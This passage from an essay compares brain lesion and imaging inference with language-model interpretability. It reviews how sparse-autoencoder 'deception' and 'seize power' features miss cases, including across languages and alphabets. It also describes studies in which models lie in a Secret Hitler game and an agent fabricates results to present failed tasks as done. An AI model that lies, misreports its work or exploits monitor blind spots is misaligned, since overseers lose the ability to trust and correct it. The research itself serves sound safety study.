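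Misses are harder to notice because someone who looks only at passages that activate a feature never sees those that should have but didn't. To find misses, Tian and colleagues gave a language model the excerpts for each feature, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. They left out the label so they wouldn't mistake a bad label for an unreliable feature.

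They tried this on a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the texts does not seem to be the cause. When people compared some of the failed texts with the original excerpts, without knowing which texts had failed, they rated 79% as indistinguishable in content, compared with 83% for genuine excerpts.

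Only about 6% of the well-labelled features had this problem, but the researchers had already excluded nearly four-fifths of their sample, either because a feature was too rare to supply 15 excerpts or because it did not respond reliably to shortened versions of its own examples. A feature for something as uncommon as a plan to seize power could easily be excluded. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million.

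In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences and the larger model Gemma 3 27B to test whether features respond to the same content in different words and languages. Karne selected features whose labels described content and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In reworded English, these features failed to respond to the same content 15% of the time in an early layer and 7% in a late one. In Serbian, they failed 21% of the time in the early layer and 30% in the late one.

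Serbian has two alphabets, and converting a sentence from one to the other changes only the letters. In the late layer, the features missed 26% of sentences in the Latin alphabet and 35% in Cyrillic, which is probably much rarer in the training text. Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active earlier. Even so, a monitor built on a "deception" feature might work well in English but miss the same lie in Serbian, and its users couldn't tell this from the label.

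### How training creates gaps

Some misses result directly from how an SAE learns. Suppose a model represents deception by a direction $w_1$ and phishing, a kind of deception, by a direction $w_2$. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A novel about a liar produces the activity $w_1$, and a phishing email produces $w_1 + w_2$.

The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction. On a phishing email both features are active with strength 1, so the penalty on activity is $2\lambda$. Now change the direction of the "phishing" feature to $w_1 + w_2$, and let the "deception" feature switch off whenever "phishing" is on. The SAE still reconstructs every text perfectly, but on a phishing email the penalty falls to

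$$\lambda \lVert w_1 + w_2 \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Training therefore favours a dictionary whose "deception" feature is inactive on phishing emails, although the model represents deception there as strongly as before. Researchers call this absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the general result, which comes from Chanin and colleagues. The survey distinguishes absorption from splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. For example, "deception" might split into separate features for fraud, bluffing and white lies.

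Researchers usually measure absorption using the first letter of a word, because they can check whether it is present. They train a probe to find the direction for a letter such as S, select the features that detect the letter best, and count the cases in which those features fail (*Tree SAE*, 2026). The survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries, but notes that these figures depend on thresholds set by hand.

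*C²R* (2026) tested a standard dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and found an absorption rate of 0.20 even though the average label score was 0.92, so good label scores do not rule out absorption. Splitting was much less of a problem, with a score of 1.12, where 1 means none. A modified training method reduced absorption to 0.06 and kept the label score at 0.92. Changes to training may therefore remove much of the absorption, but nobody knows whether results for first letters carry over to a concept like deception.

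Several features can also share one label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features from two small models. Of these, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Someone who reports that "the deception feature" was inactive may have checked only one of several features with that label.

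### Other dictionaries, other features

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, varying just the starting numbers. Only 30% of the features appeared in both of the SAEs they compared.

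Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 smaller dictionaries for the older model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so their figures don't contradict each other.

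The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activity space in every dictionary, so each dictionary seems to divide that region differently.

A researcher who finds a "seize power" feature can train a few more dictionaries and check whether the feature reappears. If it does, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. The label could still be wrong, because automated labelling gives plausible descriptions even to features from networks with random weights.

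### A "seize power" feature in numbers

Suppose that the feature does come back and that its label is reasonably good. All the numbers in this example are invented. The feature is active in 90% of episodes in which the model pursues power, where an episode is one whole conversation or task. It is also active in 5% of the rest, which include stories about coups, warnings about dictators and refusals to help with election fraud. The Bayes factor is 0.90/0.05, or 18, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area. If the model pursues power in 1% of episodes, the probability that it is doing so when the feature is active is

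$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

In 10,000 episodes, the feature would be active in 90 of the 100 with power-seeking and in 495 of the 9,900 without it. A reviewer who read all 585 would find a real case about once in every six or seven. The result changes a great deal with the prior and with the false alarm rate:

| Prior probability of power-seeking | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
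|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 33% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

A prior of 1% would be very high for an assistant that answers questions about cooking, but might be far too low for an agent in a test designed to elicit power-seeking. Reducing the feature's false alarms helps much more than detecting the last few cases of power-seeking. With a prior of 1%, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the posterior from 15% to 48%, while detecting all cases instead of 90% raises it only to 17%.

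A feature's inactivity is also evidence, and here it would lower the probability of power-seeking from 1% to about 0.1%. But if the feature were active in only half of the power-seeking episodes, its inactivity would lower the probability only to about 0.5%. The inactivity of a feature that misses many such episodes is therefore weak evidence against power-seeking.

The 5% false-alarm rate also depends on what people use the model for. Suppose that 400 of the 9,900 harmless episodes are about power, and that the feature is active in all of them but in only 1% of the other 9,500. The total is still 495 false alarms. On a service for writing fiction, where perhaps 40% of harmless episodes are about power, the same feature would be active in about 41% of harmless episodes, and the posterior would drop from 15% to about 2%.

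This breakdown also shows that the feature detects the topic of power, which anyone could identify by reading the conversation. The model pursues power in 100 of the 500 episodes about it, so the probability of power-seeking in one of these episodes is 20% before anyone checks the feature. When the feature is active, the probability is 90/490, or about 18%. The feature therefore has a Bayes factor of 18 overall but is useless for detecting power-seeking within conversations about power. Hutzler's advice to judge selectivity within the task can strengthen a reverse inference from a brain scan, but here it weakens the inference.

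### Whose goal is it?

Real features could easily behave like the invented one because of how language models learn. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and what people write depends on what they want. In Anthropic's example, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Representing the aims of the plotters and the president helps a model continue a thriller about a coup, and representing the user's aims helps it give a useful answer. When developers later train the model to play an assistant, it already has ways of representing many human goals, and it may use the same ones for the assistant's goals.

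One feature can therefore be active when the model reads about a goal, refuses to help with it or acts on it. Refusals are a particular problem for a monitor, because a model that declines to help rig an election has to recognise what the user is trying to do. Its "seize power" feature might be very active even though the model is behaving well.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues published features related to deception and power-seeking. They wrote that the existence of such features alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought researchers should study when the features activate and, ideally, the circuits they belong to.

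In 2026, Anthropic reported this kind of sharing for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers asked the model to write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and extracted a pattern of activity, called an emotion vector, for each emotion. Although the vectors came from stories about fictional characters, they were also active in real conversations. The "afraid" vector rose with the dose of Tylenol a user claimed to have taken, and the "desperate" vector rose when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget during a long coding session.

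Anthropic describes the emotion vectors as mainly "local", meaning they represent whatever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is producing or about to produce. While Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may go back to reflecting Claude's own situation. Steering with the vectors changes Claude's behaviour, though researchers disagree about what the vectors track.

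Knowing where in a conversation a feature is active helps researchers interpret it. Activity on the user's words probably concerns the user, while activity as the model chooses its next action is more worrying. But activity during the model's own output is still ambiguous, because the model also writes a villain's lines when a user asks for a thriller. To find out whether a feature distinguishes a model's own conduct from the topic, researchers need episodes in which they know from other evidence what the model did.

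### Lies without "deception" features

Lying is easier to study this way than power-seeking, because experimenters can give a model a secret and ask about it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler. They gave each model an invented transcript of a game in its sixth round, in which the model was secretly the Fascist leader. The model would win if the other players elected it president, and two of them had just asked it directly which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them.

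All 38 models lied at least once, but this doesn't show that they lied often. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so a model that lied was arguably doing what the user wanted. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results cannot show whether models deceive spontaneously. The game still produced clear cases of a model making a false statement when its prompt contained the truth.

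They examined some of these lies in Gemma 2 using a public dictionary. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. A likely reason is that these labels describe topics, and a convincing lie is not about deception, since a sentence like "I am a Liberal" reads the same whether or not it is true. Absorption could also have contributed, or the lies could have depended on features with other labels.

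The group then tried to prevent lies in Llama 3.3 70B by adjusting more than 100 features, most of them labelled as related to deception. In this version the teams were Snails and Slugs, and the leader of the Slugs kept claiming to be a Snail whether the researchers turned the features fully down or fully up. The same method easily stopped the model from mentioning bananas. Turning down three deception features at once did sometimes prevent the lie, but it left the model barely coherent. Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" could also produce lies in response to prompts that had not led to any before.

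With so few trials and dictionaries, the experiment shows that deception labels can fail badly, but not how often they do. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, and did change deceptive behaviour by steering two labelled features together, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". This pair had a significantly larger effect than pairs drawn from eight other deception features. Secrecy stood out in both studies, perhaps because a liar has something to conceal even when the conversation is not about lying.

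DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success in a second task, where they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and compared the activity of about 65,000 features when it traded and when it refused. In a plot of this activity, the trades and refusals formed separate clusters.

However, the features that differed most were about securities regulation, financial transactions, trade execution and quantities in data, none of which has much to do with dishonesty. The comparison was also between trading and refusing, not between lying and telling the truth. Invitations that led to a trade may simply have contained more trading language than those that led to a refusal. With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some large differences would also appear by chance.

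### Predicting a lie before it happens

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) used unlabelled activity in a more careful design. The researchers gave the model Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist, and did not tell it to deceive anyone. In some runs it reported the problem, and in others it made up a result and presented the task as done.

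For each run, the researchers identified the first step that revealed whether it would be honest or deceptive, such as the creation of a fake file. They averaged the model's activity over the earlier steps. Using these averages from 1,500 runs, half of them deceptive, they trained a detector to judge whether a new run looked more like the honest or the deceptive ones. In a test on 500 other runs, when the detector compared one deceptive run with one honest run, it gave the deceptive one a higher score for deception 89% of the time.

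When they also removed the seven steps before the revealing step, the figure was 90%. Only long runs have activity left after this cut, so this figure and the previous one may not cover the same cases. The detectors were close to chance after the first step of a run, at 51% on average, and reached 80% after ten steps.

This method avoids the flaw in deception labels because its examples are runs in which the model did deceive, not texts about deception. It also does not require one feature to carry the information. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode the details of a task from the population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. Researchers could likewise predict a lie from a model's overall activity even when every feature labelled "deception" is inactive.

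The base rate matters here too, because half of the test runs were deceptive. With the seven steps removed, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on honest and deceptive runs) was 83%. If it did equally well on both, a positive result would have a Bayes factor of about 5. Where 1% of runs were deceptive, that result would raise the probability of deception only to about 5%.

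It is also unclear what the detector measures. An agent whose searches keep failing is probably more likely to make something up, so activity that only reflected the failures could predict the deception. A useful comparison would be a predictor that uses only the visible record of the run up to the same step. If it did equally well, the activity would add nothing to that record. The activity does seem to affect the model's behaviour, though. When Li and colleagues pushed the activity towards the honest pattern in runs that the detector had flagged, 56% of those that would have been deceptive became honest.

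They still decline to call the signal deceptive intent, because they classified the runs by what the agent did, not why. An agent might fabricate a file to make the user believe the task succeeded, or because it has learned to finish such tasks by producing a file, whatever the user comes to believe. Both runs would be labelled deceptive, so training a detector on these labels would not teach it to distinguish them.

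## Lesions and silencing in brains

Researchers can test whether a brain or a model uses a pattern of activity by disabling the active part and seeing what changes. They have used this approach on brains since the 19th century, first by studying patients with strokes and injuries, and later also by damaging or temporarily silencing chosen areas in animals.

To treat the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M., a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could form almost no lasting memories of new events, and Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls this inferring a function from a dysfunction. A scan of a healthy person might have shown that the hippocampus is active during memorising, but not that people can't memorise without it. Evidence from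 brain damage is still weaker than a proper experiment, because patients may have had other problems before the damage, such as unnoticed small strokes.

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory explained the main weakness of this reasoning with the example of a radio. If you remove a resistor, the radio may start to howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. The resistor limits a current, and the rest of the circuit howls when that current is wrong.

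A lesion can show that a part is needed for X, meaning that X fails without it. This does not show that the part carries out X or a particular step of it. A radio needs its power cord to play a concert, but the cord does not choose the station. A part can also carry out X without being needed for it, if another part can take over.

A lesion can stop an animal from pursuing a goal without changing how much the animal wants it. Suppose a rat stops pressing a lever for food after a lesion. It may have lost its appetite, forgotten what the lever does or become unable to move its paw properly. The rat needed the missing tissue to get food in all three cases, but only the first involves a change in how much it wants the food. Putting free food in front of the rat would help separate the first two cases, because a rat without an appetite will leave it and a forgetful one will eat it.

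### Effects at a distance

A stroke can disrupt brain regions it didn't damage, an effect the neurologist Constantin von Monakow called diaschisis. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* explains that a healthy region loses activity because it suddenly stops receiving signals from the damaged one. A doctor who examines the patient soon after the stroke may therefore find a deficit caused by reduced activity in undamaged tissue.

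Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated brain lesions in a model of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They removed parts of the model, calculated how much activity fell elsewhere, and worked out what a researcher would conclude. Using any conventional form of lesion inference, a researcher would readily assign functions to the wrong structures. The simulation can't show how often this happens with real patients, because its results depend on assumptions about how activity spreads.

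In some cases, a second lesion reverses the effect of the first. In the 1960s James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped turning towards objects on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus, a structure that helps direct the gaze, from the other side of the brain, and the cats began turning towards the objects again.

The usual explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colliculus triggers a turn when its total input is above 3. It receives 4 from the eyes and 6 from the cortex, and inhibition from the other colliculus subtracts 4, which leaves 6. Without the cortex, the total is 0, so the cat ignores the object. Removing the other colliculus as well raises the total to 4, and the cat turns. Someone who saw only the second operation might conclude that the colliculus's function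 is to make cats ignore things, which is the mistake Gregory described with the resistor.

Young and colleagues built a simple network that reproduced this kind of restored behaviour. They could work out from lesions what its parts contributed, but their method required knowing how the parts were connected.

### Temporary silencing and permanent damage

Researchers often prefer temporary silencing to permanent lesions because it gives the brain less time to adapt. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard discovered by chance that silencing also has a problem. The group had trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that helps control the paw, and the rats could no longer do the task.

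According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky accidentally damaged part of one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the damaged area completely with a toxin. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not practised in the meantime.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found the same mismatch in zebra finches, which sing a song they learned when young. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif in five birds, the birds sang within about twenty minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches. Five other birds with permanent lesions of Nif did not sing on the first day, but when they started again on the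 second, their songs were much the same as before the lesions.

To see what happened in between, the group recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current. In the four birds that lost most of Nif on that side, HVC activity dropped sharply and then recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded, but the birds sang normally by the second day. They had little time to relearn a song, and the recovered version had all the quirks of the original.

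Otchy and colleagues think that HVC can produce the song without Nif but malfunctions when it suddenly loses Nif's input, and that its neurons then become easier to excite until they fire normally again. A computer model that adjusted this way recovered similarly, though they do not rule out other mechanisms. They call Nif's role in adult song "permissive" because suddenly stopping Nif's activity can disrupt the song even though Nif supplies none of the information needed to produce it. An "instructive" part supplies information or a computation that the system can't get elsewhere. The silencing experiment alone would have given the same result for either role.

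Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which silencing a part that contributes seems to make no difference. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Nuo Li's group on an area at the front of the mouse motor cortex. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of this area predicts which movement it will make. When Li's group briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period. Each side can apparently keep the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. Had the group silenced only one side at a time, they might have concluded that neither was needed to hold the plan. Language models can also compensate for missing parts, so ablating a part may not reveal its contribution.

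### Maps that follow blood vessels

Unlike lesions that experimenters place deliberately, strokes occur where arteries become blocked. To locate a function from strokes, researchers usually test one voxel at a time, checking whether patients with damage there are more likely to have a deficit in that function. This assumes that damage to one voxel is independent of damage to the others, which is false because voxels supplied by the same artery tend to be damaged together.

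Suppose a function depends on area A and is lost if either half of A is damaged. Area B has nothing to do with the function, but it shares an artery with A. Of 100 patients, 20 have a stroke that damages B and the left half of A, and 20 have one that damages B and the right half. The other 60 have strokes elsewhere. All 40 patients with the deficit have damage to B, while only 20 have damage to any given part of A. A voxel-by-voxel analysis will therefore associate the deficit most strongly with B.

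Testing for this error in real patients is difficult because nobody knows the true location of the function. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, therefore invented the deficits. They took brain scans from 581 stroke patients, chose a voxel, and pretended that everyone with damage there had lost some function. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the resulting region. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 mm, more than half the width of a cube with the volume of Broca's area.

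The errors were also systematic. They tended to follow the branches of the arteries, so adding more patients of the same kind would only make researchers more confident in the wrong location. When the group used whole areas instead of single voxels, the average error was 15.9 mm.

Studies disagree about which brain damage causes spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of the world. Some evidence points to two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe, but a well-known lesion study placed the critical damage in the temporal lobe. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that damage to either of the first two areas could cause, and the standard analysis wrongly placed the critical damage in the temporal lobe. The same error may explain the disagreement. They claim only that the earlier result is compatible with neglect arising from damage to either area,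 not that neglect really arises this way.

They recommend training a classifier on the whole pattern of damage instead. In the neglect simulation, the classifier correctly identified 80% of the patients with the invented deficit and 97% of those without it, and the voxels it weighted most heavily fell in the two correct areas. The method needs hundreds or thousands of patients. Replying to critics in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) argued that anyone who uses strokes to locate functions needs such a method, even for a function with a single location, because the problem comes from the shape of the lesions.

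Later evidence is more favorable to the standard analysis. Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses*, ran 384,780 simulated studies using scans from 959 stroke survivors. Whole-pattern methods produced maps that overlapped better with the true area, but the voxel-by-voxel method found more of the true area. Large and varied samples did reliably better than restricted ones. This is compatible with what Mah's group found, since varied strokes are less likely to damage the same two areas together. Adding more strokes of a similar kind would not help.

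The two studies disagree about whether to correct for lesion size. Mah's group warned that correcting for it would add further distortion, but Moore's group got the best results by controlling for it directly. They also used different measures of error, so a map's overlap could improve while its centre was still in the wrong place.

Lesion studies have had real successes despite their errors of location. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, report that lesion location now accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of chronic aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. A good prediction of severity is useful to a doctor even if nobody knows what the damaged tissue used to do. Fridriksson and colleagues also argue that imaging shows which regions are engaged in a task, while lesions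 show which are necessary for it. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cites a study of nearly 500 stroke patients that linked language deficits to specific places in the right hemisphere as well as the left, a pattern researchers could easily have missed by studying only a few striking cases.

### Double dissociation

A single dissociation is a case in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. For example, a patient may be unable to read abstract words like "justice" but have no trouble with concrete words like "table". This could be because the brain handles the two kinds of word separately, but it could also be because abstract words are harder, so that any damage to a shared reading system affects them first.

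A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern, who can read "justice" but not "table". If abstract words were just harder to read, nobody should lose only the concrete ones. Researchers prized double dissociations for this reason, and Young, Hilgetag and Scannell describe them as the "gold standard" for assigning functions to structures. Another example is the patients who were impaired at using tools but not at recognising actions, or the reverse, which was hard to reconcile with the mirror neuron theory.

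Even so, a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut examined an artificial network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Damage to one set of connections hurt the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to another set hurt concrete words more. The second set belonged to a clean-up stage that helped the network settle on a precise meaning. Concrete words relied on this stage more because they had more features of meaning in the network. The double dissociation reflected a real division of labour, but not the division between concrete and abstract words that a psychologist would have guessed from the two deficits.

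Plaut also found that equally large lesions in the same place could have quite different effects. Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett developed this point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000). They randomly damaged a network that had learned to form English plurals and past tenses, and found double dissociations among the more extreme results.

A rough calculation shows how chance variation between lesions can mislead. Suppose that lesions of a certain size reduce the scores on two tasks to 50 out of 100 on average, and that each score varies independently from lesion to lesion with a standard deviation of 15. The gap between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 21. Of 200 damaged networks, about six should score at least 40 points higher on the first task, and about six should do so on the second. If somebody published only the most striking case of each kind,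 those two cases would look like excellent evidence for two modules.

Chance of this sort can't explain a double dissociation that recurs in large, unselected groups of patients, with damage in one place regularly causing one deficit and damage in another causing the other. *From Action to Cognition* also defends lesion studies by arguing that their chief contribution has been to divide abilities into components, whatever tissue those components depend on, rather than to locate functions. This is a reasonable defence against errors of location, but Plaut's network is still a problem for it, because the two deficits suggested components that did not exist.

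### An area that tracks decisions

Recording and silencing experiments conflict most clearly in studies of how monkeys judge motion. A monkey watches a patch of jumbled movement for about a second, decides its overall direction, and reports the decision by looking at one of two targets. Area MT, the monkey's counterpart of the human region V5, responds to the motion. The firing of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal lobe, more closely resembles the decision itself. It gradually rises or falls while the monkey watches, faster when the motion is stronger, as if the neurons were adding up the evidence.

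In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas and then silenced each with muscimol. They measured how closely a neuron followed the monkey's decisions by its choice probability, which is the chance of correctly telling the two choices apart from the neuron's firing when the motion on the screen is the same. A choice probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

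| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

Silencing the area whose activity closely followed the monkeys' decisions had almost no effect, even though MT, which barely followed them, was essential. A failed injection is unlikely to explain the lack of effect, because electrodes beside the injection site confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing. Nor had the drug used to silence MT just made the monkeys drowsy, since they did well again when the researchers moved the motion to a part of the screen that the silenced cells did not cover.

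Silencing LIP did affect performance on another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. Katz and colleagues suggested that the decision signals in LIP might be feedback from other areas or a by-product of long training. They also accepted that LIP might take part in decisions alongside other areas that could support those decisions without it.

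They had looked for signs that the brain was compensating and found none. But Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found it when they silenced about one and a half times as much tissue. Two of their four monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In most sessions this bias had faded almost completely by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

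Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". Averaging over a long session could hide an effect that lasts only a few hundred trials, and a smaller injection may shorten the effect further by leaving enough working cells nearby. They also suggest that the motion in the earlier experiment was so easy to see that the monkeys had less need to add up evidence over time.

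In 2019 Yang Zhou and David Freedman found another reason why the first experiment might have missed an effect. Katz's group had placed one of the targets, but not the moving stimulus, in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells covered. When Zhou and Freedman put the moving stimulus there instead, as Katz's group had suggested, silencing LIP impaired the monkeys' decisions more than it did with a target there.

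LIP therefore influences decisions, but it is less clear how. The bias in Jeurissen's monkeys resembles mild spatial neglect. If LIP were adding up the evidence, one might expect silencing it to make monkeys less sensitive to that evidence, but this effect was inconsistent. Jeurissen's group reply that the LIP in the other half of the brain was still working and represents the evidence for both choices. Alternatively, LIP may mainly help select where to look. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* partly supports this, since silencing LIP influenced monkeys' choices more when they chose with their eyes than when they chose by reaching.

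A choice probability of 0.70 is good evidence about what the monkey will choose, and without the silencing experiments it would also have seemed good evidence that LIP makes the choice. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, published in 2026, measures choice signals in MT and another visual area before and after silencing the neurons there. This can help separate the part of a signal that influences the decision from the part that does not.

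### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Lesions in different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom. Amnesia, for example, sometimes follows damage outside the hippocampus. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping to explain such cases. They reasoned that the lesion sites might all be connected to one network, and that disturbing this network anywhere could produce the symptom.

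The method uses scans of healthy people to find out which regions rise and fall in activity together. Let $C$ be a table of these correlations, with one row for each region, and let $m_s$ be a list that marks where patient $s$ has damage. Multiplying the two picks out the rows of the damaged regions, which show what those regions are normally connected to. The final map adds up the results for all the patients:

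$$\text{map} = \sum_{s} m_s C$$

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, pointed out what happens when the lesions are widely scattered. The sum then includes rows from all over the table, so it approaches the sum of every row. That total is the same for every disease, because $C$ always comes from healthy people. It mostly shows which regions are well connected in general. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the correlation between the map and this total was already above 0.62.

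The group reanalysed 102 published maps for conditions including addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and stuttering, and 78 showed a significant trace of general connectedness. They also took the lesions from a study of people who had lost the sense of controlling their own actions, and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The resulting maps typically correlated with the original at 0.75 or more. A map that random damage can reproduce so closely is poor evidence that a particular ability needs a particular network.

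The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials have relied on the method, and that some used it to decide where to stimulate patients' brains. Boes replied that his group already knew about the problem and dealt with it by comparing patients with well-matched groups who have different symptoms. He also recommended testing whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients, and said his laboratory's maps often do.

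*‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) describes the arguments that followed. Fox and Shan Siddiqi reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps were specific to the conditions. Siddiqi said that van den Heuvel's team had left out the statistical tests that show this. Van den Heuvel doubts that further testing can fix a method that draws every map from the same table. František Váša, who has not used the method, thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

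Váša's view seems the most reasonable so far. The 102 published maps had an average absolute correlation of 0.40 with each other, so calling them nearly identical is an exaggeration. The equation also allows the maps to differ, since lesions that cluster in different places pick out different rows. But when van den Heuvel and colleagues compared 78 maps with maps from random artificial lesions, 70 did not differ even by a lenient standard. Predicting new patients' symptoms would be a better test than any comparison of maps, and a 2020 study of stroke patients found that the method did this poorly.

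In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Hirabayashi (2026) points out that lesion network mapping starts from real damage but infers the affected network from correlations. Even a reliable map therefore can't identify which connection causes a symptom, or whether a doctor should excite or inhibit the target. Hirabayashi proposes treating each map as a hypothesis and testing it in animals first, by activating or silencing particular cells and pathways while measuring behaviour and whole-brain activity.

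## Removing parts of artificial networks

Ablating part of a language model avoids several of the problems of brain lesions. The damage doesn't follow blood vessels, and the experimenter can undo it at once, repeat it exactly and watch every other number in the model while it happens. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this as almost the opposite of most causal research, because researchers know every connection in the system but not what they mean.

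Researchers usually ablate part of a model while it is running. They let the model process a prompt as far as the chosen part, overwrite that part's output, and let the rest of the computation continue. The part might be a unit, an SAE feature, an attention head (which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones), or a whole layer.

### The replacement value

Researchers can remove part of a network by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many inputs (mean ablation), or its output on a different input (resample ablation).

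The choice can change the verdict. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever two units, A and B, add up to more than 15. A is always at 10. B is at 10 for harmful requests and at 2 for harmless ones, so its average over equal numbers of both is 6. The intact model refuses harmful requests (20) and answers harmless ones (12). If a researcher replaces one unit during a harmful request, this happens:

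| Replacement | A replaced | B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 + 10 = 10, answers | 10 + 0 = 10, answers |
| Average | 10 + 10 = 20, refuses | 10 + 6 = 16, refuses |
| Value from a harmless request | 10 + 10 = 20, refuses | 10 + 2 = 12, answers |

Only B distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Zero ablation makes both units look necessary for refusing, although A is needed only for the model to refuse at all, not to decide which requests to refuse. Mean ablation makes both look as if they do nothing. The researcher could catch this mistake by also trying harmless requests, because the model refuses everything when B is stuck at 6. Resampling from a harmless request gives the right answer, but resampling from another harmful request would have changed nothing.

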